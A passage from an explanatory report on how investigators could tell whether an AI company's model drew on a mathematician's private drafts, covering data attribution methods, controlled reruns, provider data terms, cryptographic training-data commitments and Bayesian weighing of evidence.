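2. Train a model on each version and record its loss on the chosen output.
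3. Use the attribution method to predict each of those losses without training.
4. Rank the models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and compare the two rankings.

If no two models tie, the score is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A perfect prediction of the order scores 1, and random guesses score 0 on average. If a method predicts the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for four models and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the sum of d² is 2 and the score is 0.8.

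*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method designed to do well on this measure with a reasonable amount of computation. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the weights, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and averages the results over several separately trained models.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) took the opposite approach and calculated the influence function exactly, by working backwards through every recorded step of training. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Google's language model, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell when they removed more of the data, because the formula assumes small changes.

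MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each output. A company could hardly do this for a full pretraining run, but might for a short fine-tuning stage. The LDS also tests a different task from the one in a dispute. Removing 1% of the image classifier's data takes out 500 pictures, and a method can predict their combined effect well while misjudging the effect of individual pictures.

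Retraining takes too much compute for models much larger than these, so *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested its method, TrackStar, by training the finished model for one more step on a text that TrackStar ranked highly and measuring how much more likely the output became. TrackStar corrects each gradient and compresses it to about 65,000 numbers, then scores a training text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the output's. This made it possible to search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-weight model's training data.

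On factual questions, ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Some of TrackStar's passages only made a name more familiar or showed what kind of answer to expect. As with sources in a model's context, the texts that support a statement may not be the ones that led the model to make it.

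Chang and colleagues also found that results from small tests can be misleading. They scored each method by how high in its ranking a sentence stating the fact first appeared, where 1 means always at the top. TRAK scored 0.401 when picking from about 300 sentences and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

### Tests with a known source

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the right texts when the researchers know which texts those are. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To test a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only the rarer one, and trained a second model. Then, for each fact that only the first model had learned, they looked at the ten most influential sentences.

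With the best method, 35% of those sentences mentioned both names when the models were trained on a general collection of texts, and 26% when they were trained on Wikipedia. The results were sometimes better for grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. For words like "himself", 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%.

Most of the other high-ranking sentences were at least related to the fact. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the scoring method gives extra weight to short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame". These models were tiny by current standards, and influence may match content more closely in larger ones, as Chang and colleagues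 found.

Newer methods do better when the candidates are documents that researchers wrote for the test. *DataDignity* (2026) trained language models further on invented encyclopedia articles, asked questions about them, and tried to identify the article behind each answer. A ranking model trained for this task beat the best of eleven search methods in 41 of 45 comparisons. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual calculation by training the model slightly towards and away from its own output, then measuring which training texts become easier or harder to predict. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but still calls attribution a "fundamental open problem".

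### Single documents have tiny effects

In Grosse and colleagues' measurements, an influence of 1 means adding a copy of a training text would make the output about 2.7 times as likely. For the eight outputs they plotted, no text had an influence above 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10% in likelihood.

Experiments on memorization also suggest that one appearance usually leaves little trace. Huang and colleagues inserted new passages once each into the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model could then reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens, and fewer with larger training batches. When models seemed to have memorized a passage from a single appearance, often the training data contained variants that the count had missed, or the model could already write the passage before seeing it.

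Better methods can measure a small effect more precisely, but they can't make it larger. If a draft raised the chance of reaching a key step from 10% to 11%, ten of every eleven successful runs would have succeeded without it. A rare document with an unusual idea might have a much larger effect, the kind attribution is most likely to detect.

### Several sources contain the same information

When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that supported each fact, accuracy on the Wikipedia facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The full model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model still got about 60% of those right, probably because other sentences provided enough clues. It missed the other 261, but the overall fall was smaller because it also got some facts right that the full model had missed. Removing Warsaw, for example, eliminated a plausible wrong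 answer to questions about other capitals.

Removing one copy at a time can make every copy look unimportant, as with repeated pages in a model's context. A company could solve this for a series of drafts by scoring them as a group, together with any practice problems derived from them. This doesn't work if a published paper contains the same step. Removing the drafts would then change very little, and a perfect method would correctly give them a low influence score, even if the model had learned from both the drafts and the paper.

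### Chance affects the finished model

Because retraining on the same data gives a different model each time, Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second comes from chance in training, and no method that predicts from the data alone can remove it.

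Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on a proof step typically varies by 0.1 from model to model by chance, and that training on a draft changes it by 0.01. A company would have to train about 800 models with the draft and 800 without it for the draft's effect to be twice the standard error.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, then asking how this particular model would have turned out without the example. That question is also more relevant to a dispute over a particular proof. But to answer it, the company needs a complete record of the training run and must do the calculation for the version of the model that wrote the step.

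### Training happens in stages

Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. examined only pretraining data, so an analysis like theirs would miss any customer conversations used in post-training. MAGIC's results show that extending the methods to fine-tuning is mostly a technical problem. If a model learned from another model's output, the investigator would also have to trace that output to the training data of the model that produced it.

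Tracing an output is harder when the model was trained with reinforcement learning. If a company turned a user's lemma into a practice problem, practicing on it would change how the model attempts later problems, and those attempts would become new training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that these later changes are part of the example's effect, so replaying the recorded data without the example gives an incomplete answer. Even with a better algorithm, the investigator has to decide whether to keep the later attempts fixed or let the model generate new ones, and the two choices can give different results.

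### Approximations add errors

Researchers have made the most progress on approximation error. Many methods assume that developers trained the model with stochastic gradient descent, a simple procedure, but nearly all developers now use a more complex one, AdamW. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected for this and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate (which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights). For Llama 3.2, a newer model with 1 billion weights, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

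The remaining error grows with the number of training steps after the example. Tracing would therefore be more accurate in the Navier–Stokes case, because any data from the August sessions could only have entered late in training.

Methods that need less computation have other weaknesses. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that treating the model as linear adds substantial error but still lets TRAK separate very influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that ability. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in large language models, influence scores can be only weakly related to the measured effect of deleting examples or changing their weight. More computing power should reduce these errors, but none of these tests used a model close in size to the one OpenAI used.

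### Ideas can lack shared words

Text tracing can't connect a draft and a proof that express the same idea in different notation. Gradient methods sometimes can, as the story of the man in the desert suggests, and they will probably improve. But a high influence score doesn't show how the draft affected the model. The draft might have supplied the key step, or only made the model more likely to use a certain notation or style of argument. A specialist has to read the draft and judge which is more likely, then test that judgment, for example by rewriting the draft without the key step and recalculating its influence.

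There may also be no single source for an idea. A model can combine a technique from one paper with an estimate from another to produce an idea that appears in neither. Attribution would then correctly spread the influence over both papers and many similar ones.

### Choosing what to trace

The formula must be applied to a specific output. As with attribution to context, in the Navier–Stokes case that should be the earliest message containing the disputed step, not the final proof. The calculation takes everything in the model's context as given, so it would explain little about a step that an agent had copied from another agent's message.

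The company also needs a comparison, because some document always ranks first, whether or not it had much effect. For one of Ruis and colleagues' mathematical questions, the top-ranked document was unrelated to the question. The company could score the disputed drafts and similar drafts by other mathematicians, including some that were not in the training data. A high score for the disputed drafts would mean little if the drafts outside the training data scored just as high.

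*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Both sides should therefore agree on the message, the candidate documents and the methods before anyone calculates a score.

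## Rerunning the work and showing that data was not used

Attribution methods estimate what a model would have done without a draft. A company with enough computing power can test this more directly by repeating the work without the draft. It can also use its records to argue that the draft never reached the model. These are the strongest kinds of evidence a company can offer in its defence, but both are easy to overinterpret.

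### What a rerun can show

To rerun the work, the company can use a checkpoint from before the disputed source existed, as it would to estimate an agreement rate, or train a new model without the source. The rerun should use the same prompts, tools, stored web pages and number of agents as the original.

If the system reaches the disputed method in a rerun without the source, it did not need the source. It may still have used the source in the original run, just as a student who could have solved an exam question may still have copied the answer. If the system doesn't reach the method in the rerun, that may be due to chance, so the company needs many runs, some with the source and some without.

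Suppose a company runs its system 20 times with a rival's draft in its context and 20 times without it. Specialists who don't know which runs had the draft find the disputed method in six runs with it and none without it. If the draft made no difference, those six runs could fall anywhere among the 40 with equal probability. The chance that all six had the draft would then be

p = C(20, 6) ÷ C(40, 6) = 38,760 ÷ 3,838,380 ≈ 0.01

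where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is Fisher's exact test in its one-sided form, which counts only results that favor the suspicion. If the method had appeared in just three runs, all with the draft, p would be 0.12. If it had appeared in six runs with the draft and five without, p would be 0.5, which is no evidence at all.

A p-value of 0.01 is good evidence that the draft can lead this system to the method. It does not mean there is a 99% probability that the original run used the draft, since the original system may never have had it. The 20 failures also don't prove that the system can't find the method without the draft. A system that finds the method in 14% of its runs has a 5% chance of missing it 20 times in a row.

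The test also has to expose the system to the draft in the way people suspect it was exposed. Reading a draft just before starting work probably affects a system much more than training on it once among millions of other texts. If people suspect the system was trained on the draft, a test that puts the draft in the context would exaggerate its influence.

### Repeating the Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI began training its internal model on August 28 and by September 1 had seen what it calls a step change in performance. That is too fast for pretraining, so the new training probably built on an existing base model. If so, OpenAI could return to that base model and repeat only the last stage, about eight days of training up to the proof on September 5, leaving out any data derived from customers' sessions. This would take far less computing than training from scratch. But the rerun would test only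 the data added in that stage, because the base model would still contain anything it had learned from older sessions.

The agents moved to a further-trained version during the work, so the rerun would need a clean copy of that version too. It would also need the stored web pages from the time, because the live web now contains the finished proof.

The human contribution, the follow-up prompts, is the hardest part to repeat. According to OpenAI, these prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results, which will differ in a new run, so new prompts are needed. Anyone who writes them today knows which approach worked and could steer the agents toward it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having a model summarize the results under fixed instructions, without staff choosing which ideas to keep.

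### Cost and partial substitutes

At several million dollars a run, the 40 runs in the example would cost more than $100 million. Most disputes will be cheaper to test. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. It estimates very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, so 40 reruns of one of these might cost $4,000 to $40,000. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and without the prompt nobody outside the company can match the original conditions.

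A company could also rerun only the moment when an agent first wrote the key step. It would restore that agent to its state just before the message, then let it continue several hundred times with and without the suspected page. These short runs take little compute, but they don't test the influence of ideas that had reached the agent earlier.

A company could also save money by training two small models, one with the drafts and one without, and comparing how they approach the problem. A difference would be informative, but if the models behave alike, the reason may be that neither is capable enough to use an advanced proof.

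*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) explains why unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove particular knowledge, is an inadequate shortcut. A counterfactual test needs a model that behaves as if it had never had the knowledge, but unlearning may only stop the model from mentioning it. Methods for editing a model's knowledge work mainly on separate facts, such as who wrote a book. But a proof idea can affect which lemmas a model tries and abandons, even if the model can no longer state the idea.

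Earlier experiments on memorized passages found that unlearning can also damage the model. If a damaged model fails to find the method, nobody can tell whether it lacks the idea or has become worse at mathematics.

Telling a current model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff is weaker still. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. A model told to forget August's results might never mention them but still favor the method that worked.

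### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date, partly to see whether a model can derive ideas that people had later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

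The results so far are modest. Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. Its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, it was given a function that shifts every letter five places forward, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

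These projects are more useful to an investigator as a warning that it is hard to limit training data by date. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War. Later text can get in through documents with wrong dates, or through new introductions and footnotes in old books. GPT-1900, a smaller model, had a similar problem. Its standard base model had trained on some text from after 1900, so *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* starts from a separate one.

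A model can also pick up later knowledge from other models. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's answers and to write practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits. After training, one version spoke in listicles. A company that claims a checkpoint from before August 15 is clean should also give the dates of any models that graded the checkpoint's answers or wrote its training data.

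The questions given to a model can also contain hindsight. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It scored 0.58 on its physics evaluation. But picking out the few observations that mattered requires knowing how physics developed, and much of the difficulty in 1900 was noticing them. Similarly, someone who tells an old model to look for blowup with a smooth force has done part of the work before the model proves it.

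A date-limited model may fail for reasons other than the missing idea. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Scanning errors in the old books probably explain part of the gap. For a given amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

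The result also depends on how researchers test the model. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 23 on knowledge questions when it had to write out its answers, while the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94. When the researchers instead scored models by the probability each gave to the right answer, talkie's base model led every category. An investigator could measure the probability an old checkpoint gives to the disputed step and to the alternatives, instead of asking it to write a whole proof.

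*SciTBERT* (2026) separates time periods most strictly. It is a family of models for scientific text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on text up to the end of its year. Each model also has its own tokenizer, which divides words into tokens, because a later vocabulary could reveal later terms. These models fill in missing words and cannot write proofs, and a yearly cutoff is too coarse for a dispute over three weeks in August. But a company that saves dated checkpoints during training already has a more finely spaced series of models.

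### When the data could have entered

A text can influence a model through training only if the text, or something derived from it, entered the training data before the last training step of the version that did the work. If a company can prove that it froze all its training data on June 1, a text first written in August cannot have influenced the model through training. Investigators should therefore check dates before doing any statistical analysis.

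In the Navier–Stokes case, the deadline is the last training step of the newest version that contributed to the proof, which was September 5 at the latest. August 28 is too early because training continued after that date and the agents later switched versions. Data that arrived in early September could in principle have reached the later version.

OpenAI's firm denial also covers only a limited period. On September 9, it told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period began around July 9, so the denial covers the Euler proof of August 15 but leaves out most of the year in which the pair were developing their approach.

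| Date of the Codex sessions | Training they could have reached | Covered by the denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Before about July 9 | The base model and everything after it | No |
| July 9 to August 14 | The end of the base model's training, if it ran that late, and the training from August 28 | Yes, for Buckmaster's prompts |
| August 15 to 27 | The training from August 28 | Yes, for Buckmaster's prompts |
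| August 28 to September 5 | Only later parts of that training | Yes, for Buckmaster's prompts |

The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why the denial covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out something it could not rule out a day earlier. Both would have an innocent explanation if OpenAI takes at least two months to prepare user data for training, but the company has not given its reason.

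The wording leaves other gaps. It mentions Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's, and prompts but not the files that Codex could read or the answers it wrote. To close these gaps, OpenAI would have to disclose:

- when it froze the data for the base model, and for each version that the agents used;
- the latest date of any user data in each training stage, including ratings, practice problems and text that other models wrote from user data;
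- when the agents switched versions;
- which accounts the two mathematicians used, and the training settings on each throughout the project;
- whether it ruled out the recent sessions because of a delay, because it had excluded the accounts, or because it had searched the data.

An outside auditor could check these points without publishing the training data or anyone's conversations.

### What the providers' terms allow

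A company may do less with a draft than its terms allow. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers both ChatGPT and Codex. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) lists the plans that Anthropic's current training terms cover. *Model Training Opt-Out Exception*, from ConductAtlas, a site that monitors terms of service, quotes the clause on exceptions to the opt-out.

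| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May train on content unless the user opts out | The same, for Free, Pro and Max plans |
| Business accounts | No training by default; customers can opt in | The consumer terms do not apply to Claude for Work or Claude for Education |
| Which conversations a choice affects | Opting out protects new conversations only | The 2025 terms apply to new or resumed chats and coding sessions |
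| Exceptions after opting out | Conversations the user has given feedback on | Feedback, and material flagged for safety review |

The feedback exception is easy to trigger by accident. A mathematician who has opted out of training but clicks "thumbs up" on a useful lemma may give OpenAI permission to train on the entire conversation, including a draft pasted in an hour earlier. Codex also has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which opting out in ChatGPT or through the privacy portal does not change.

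The type of account may matter more than any setting. Buckmaster says he paid for his tools out of research funds, but that doesn't show which plan he had. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that it is unclear whether an enterprise agreement covered his use of Codex. If one did, OpenAI's default was not to train on his Codex data.

Anthropic's 2025 change to its terms matters for Mestre. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that before the change, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had switched the option on. The new terms did not apply to old chats unless someone resumed them. An old conversation about Mestre's dissertation therefore became available for training under the new terms only if he agreed to training and then reopened it.

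Terms also change, so an investigator needs the version in force when the sessions took place. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy* describes a version that took effect on September 10, 2026, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. That version still permits training unless the user opts out, but the August sessions were covered by the earlier one.

Research POP points out that an agreement may treat de-identified analysis, bulk statistics, storage and human review separately from training. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI staff and colleagues analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers to study, among other things, how scientists use the model to choose research questions. The study shows that a company can examine researchers' conversations on a large scale for purposes other than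 training. Nothing in it suggests that anyone took the scientists' ideas.

### Removing names keeps the idea and loses the trail

In a document on consumer privacy, OpenAI (2025) says that before it uses ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, it separates them from users' accounts and filters out identifying information. A tool masks details such as names and phone numbers but preserves the surrounding context, so the text remains useful for training.

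Cutting the link to the account leaves the mathematics intact but removes the easiest way to find it. The company can then no longer list the training examples that came from Buckmaster, even if he asks.

This may be why OpenAI could say that it accessed no specific user data without ruling out de-identified data. An honest company with this process would have to say much the same. But the company's ignorance is not evidence that the data was harmless, because its own process caused that ignorance.

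OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, May 18 version) says the company removes deleted conversations within 30 days, except for data it has already de-identified and separated from the account, where the user had allowed training. A researcher who deletes everything after hearing of a rival's result may therefore destroy the copy linked to their account and leave the de-identified copy in place.

The policy also promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. That promise protects users, but it discourages the search that a user in a dispute would want. The researchers could hand over their drafts, so that an auditor can search for the content without restoring any names. A company could also keep a sealed index that connects each training example to an account, with an outside body holding the key. The index would make disputes much easier to settle, but the data would never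 be fully anonymous, since whoever held the key could link it back to accounts.

### Committing to the data in advance

Records that a company assembles after an accusation are less convincing than records it could not have changed. A company can create the latter with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. Before training, the company can hash every data file, combine the hashes into one and publish it. The published hash reveals nothing about the data, but if the company later swaps a file, the hash will no longer match.

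This fixes the list of files but does not prove that the company trained the model on them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights.

An earlier scheme, proof of learning, shows the basic idea. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer saves a series of checkpoints and records, for each one, the weights, the data used to reach them, and other details needed to continue training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the stated data, and rejects the record if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint. Checking every step would mean repeating the whole training run, so in practice the verifier checks a sample.

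Sampling catches large frauds much better than small ones. Suppose a company divides its record into 1,000 segments and leaves a disputed draft out of one. A verifier who checks 50 segments at random has a 5% chance of picking that segment. If the verifier knows that the draft did not exist before August 15, they can skip every earlier segment and perhaps check all the rest.

A second difficulty is that rounding makes it hard to reproduce training exactly, so the verifier has to accept checkpoints that nearly match. The effect of training on a single draft could be small enough to fall within that tolerance and go undetected.

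Choi and colleagues' paper offers a more sensitive check. A model briefly predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so a verifier with the saved checkpoints can measure the loss on a disputed draft at each one and look for a sudden, temporary drop. A membership test on the finished model would miss this drop because the effect would have faded. In the paper's experiments, its procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known against proof of learning. Training on a paraphrase of the draft or a practice problem derived from it would probably cause a smaller drop, so the verifier should test those as well.

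Developers have had little reason to adopt such schemes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that they may not want to reveal their weights and training records to anyone. In principle, cryptographic proofs could let a verifier check the training without seeing the data, but *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on such proofs as being at an early stage. It also found that developers usually made general, unverifiable claims about their data, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These stages are the most likely to involve customers' conversations.

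A commitment proves which files a company used, but it cannot prove where their contents came from, even with better cryptography. If someone wrote a practice problem after reading a customer's draft, the problem would appear on the list as an ordinary file with a valid hash.

### The forgeability objection

A company might hope to prove from the weights alone that it never trained on a draft. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a reason why this cannot work in general. It calls two datasets forgeable if, for every training record made with one, someone can produce a valid record with the other that leads to the same weights, within an allowed error ε. If ε is zero, then

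H_D(w) = H_D′(w)

where H_D(w) is the set of all models that training on dataset D can reach from the starting weights w, and H_D′(w) is the same for dataset D′. If D contains the draft and D′ does not, the finished weights fit both histories.

The one-weight model that always predicts the number θ shows how this can happen. Its gradient for a number y is 2(θ − y). Training usually updates the weights using the average gradient of a small batch of examples. That average is 2(θ − 4) both for a batch containing 2 and 6 and for one containing 3 and 5. The two batches move the weight by exactly the same amount, so a company that trained on the 6 could present a record that doesn't include it.

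The objection is correct about weights, but it doesn't rule out other evidence. To forge a record, a company has to choose the substitute batches after it knows which gradients it needs to match. It can't do this if it committed to its data and their order before training. Choi and colleagues propose a way for the company to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it can't pick convenient batches later.

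Forging is also much harder for a real model than for the toy one. A substitute batch has to match the gradient for billions of weights instead of one, at every step where the draft had an effect. The equation applies if two datasets are forgeable, but it doesn't show that every pair is. But a forger only has to match the gradient as closely as the verifier requires, and the verifier has to allow some mismatch because of rounding. So it is safer to rely on an advance commitment than on the difficulty of the calculation.

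Another reply is that the equation concerns what is possible, while a dispute concerns what probably happened. Someone could perhaps assemble harmless texts that make a model favor a random canary it never saw, but nobody would expect that to happen by accident. If the objection holds, weights alone also can't strictly prove either that a company trained on a draft or that it didn't. Storage logs, file dates and messages from the time don't depend on the weights, so they can still support either conclusion.

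If OpenAI made no commitment in August 2026, making one now would not prove anything about August. OpenAI can still open its existing records to an auditor, who would have to judge whether anyone had altered them.

### What researchers can do beforehand

Researchers can also use hashes to prove that they had a draft by a certain date. They calculate the draft's hash, post it publicly, and release the draft later. They must keep the exact file, since even a corrected typo changes the hash. For a short statement, such as a single lemma, they should add a long random string before hashing. Otherwise a rival could guess likely wordings and check each one against the published hash. A dated hash shows that the researchers had the idea by that date, but not whether anyone else got it from them.

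They should also keep their own record of how they used AI, separate from the provider's platform, as Research POP's summary recommends. The most useful entries in a dispute would be those the provider may no longer be able to reconstruct: which account and product they used, the training settings, when they first uploaded each key step, and which answers they rated.

Before uploading a draft, researchers could give the system only the problem statement, 20 times, from a fresh account with memory switched off, and save the answers. These would show what the system produces without the draft, a baseline that nobody can be sure of recreating after the upload. The prompts would reveal the researchers' interest in the problem, so a business account with training off by default would be safer.

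The draft may also pass through companies other than the model's developer. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that from July to November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords, access keys and web addresses. Each secret went to only one provider, so any later attempt to use it would reveal where it had leaked. Moore found that three providers had been breached without knowing it, that resellers had logged prompts, and that some services had ignored privacy settings. A privacy setting in the developer's own app does not protect a draft sent through a reseller.

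Some laboratories and funders have made their own rules. 张 reports that Samuel Mehr, who studies auditory cognition at the University of Auckland, forbids students to upload protected information to commercial language models. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, forbids reviewers to upload confidential grant applications. The Wellcome rule covers a leak that applicants can't prevent, because they don't control a reviewer's account settings.

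A company can still find the same result independently. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Resolution, told reporters that published knowledge is enough for AI agents to keep making discoveries without anyone's private data. Good records make such independent discoveries easier to recognize.

For the most sensitive work, researchers can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers, so that the draft never reaches a provider. They need suitable hardware and may lose some features of the commercial services. But they can keep the exact weights, prompts and tools, and run the same model with and without the draft years later.

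## Weighing the evidence

An investigation may end with a matching method, the same odd mistake in both proofs, a membership test that found nothing and a firm denial. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much each of these should change the estimated chance of a leak. Courts have long combined similar evidence in disputes over songs, trade secrets and inventions.

### The odds calculation

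In its odds form, the rule is

odds of a leak after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | leak) ÷ P(evidence | no leak)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a ÷ (a + b), so odds of 1 to 9 mean 10%.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a mathematician suspects that a draft leaked into a company's AI system. An investigator puts the odds of a leak at 1 to 9 before comparing the two proofs, then receives three pieces of evidence.

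| Evidence | Probability with a leak | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Both proofs take the same route | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Both contain the same odd mistake | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A membership test finds nothing | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |

A leak is still unlikely if the matching route is the only evidence, because the system would take that route three times in ten without seeing the draft. The shared mistake is much stronger evidence of a leak. A system that had seen the draft would usually not repeat the mistake, but one that hadn't would almost never make it.

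The membership test changes almost nothing. It would detect a leak 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, so it finds nothing in 90% of cases with a leak and 95% of cases without one. If the company instead let an auditor search all its training data and logs, the search might have a 90% chance of finding a leaked draft. With the same false alarm rate, finding nothing would then lower the probability of a leak from 91% to about 51%.

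A bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an innocent company would deny the leak and so would most companies that had leaked the draft without knowing it. A denial counts for more if it makes a specific claim that an outsider could check.

### Changing the starting odds and the agreement rate

The result depends heavily on the starting probability of a leak, or prior, and on the agreement rate. The parties will probably dispute both. Investigators can estimate the agreement rate by running a system that never had the draft. This table gives the chance of a leak based on the matching route alone, still assuming that a system with the draft would take that route nine times in ten.

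| Prior | Agreement rate 90% | Agreement rate 30% | Agreement rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 99% |

If the agreement rate is 90%, the match has no value as evidence, whatever the prior. With all three pieces of evidence from the hypothetical case, a prior of 1% rises to 46%, and a prior of 50% rises to 99%. Investigators should therefore report a range and say which assumptions produce each end.

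One way to set the prior is to multiply the chance that the draft reached the system by the chance that the system would then use it. If these are 20% and 50%, the prior is 10%. If an investigator then finds in the logs that an agent opened the draft, the first number becomes 100% and the prior rises to 50%. The matching route alone would then raise the chance of a leak to 75%.

The prior probability of a leak must not depend on the similarity between the proofs. That similarity is usually why people suspect a leak, so they can easily count it twice, once in the prior and again as evidence.

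The chance of a leak also depends on how often systems make the mistake independently. If both sides used AI tools that tend to make it, a system that hadn't seen the draft might make it 10% of the time instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 30 to 3, and the chance of a leak, given both the route and the mistake, would be 50% instead of 91%.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when there was a leak and when there wasn't. Otherwise, the ratio for the second piece has to take the first into account:

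P(second | first, leak) ÷ P(second | first, no leak)

In the hypothetical case, the 0.01 should therefore be how often leak-free systems that took the same route make the mistake. If the route makes the mistake more likely, and 20% of those systems make it, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 and the chance of a leak is only 33%.

Expert opinions can overlap too. If three specialists say the shared route is unusual, they are all describing one match. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each specialist would give a 75% chance of a leak, when the match supports only 25%. Membership tests on one model also overlap, because most use the same token probabilities. Matching terms and symbols may all come from one published paper.

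Differences between the proofs are also evidence. Suppose the draft had nine other odd features, each as likely to pass through a leak as the mistake was, and none of them appears in the company's proof. Each absence multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.7 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. If the absences were independent, the nine together would lower the probability of a leak from 91% to about 31%. They probably aren't independent, since a leak that passed on only the general idea would leave out all nine at once, so the true figure is between 31% and 91%.

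### How sure one has to be

The probability at which it makes sense to act depends on the cost of being wrong. If F is the cost of wrongly finding a leak and M is the cost of missing a real one, the threshold is

F ÷ (F + M)

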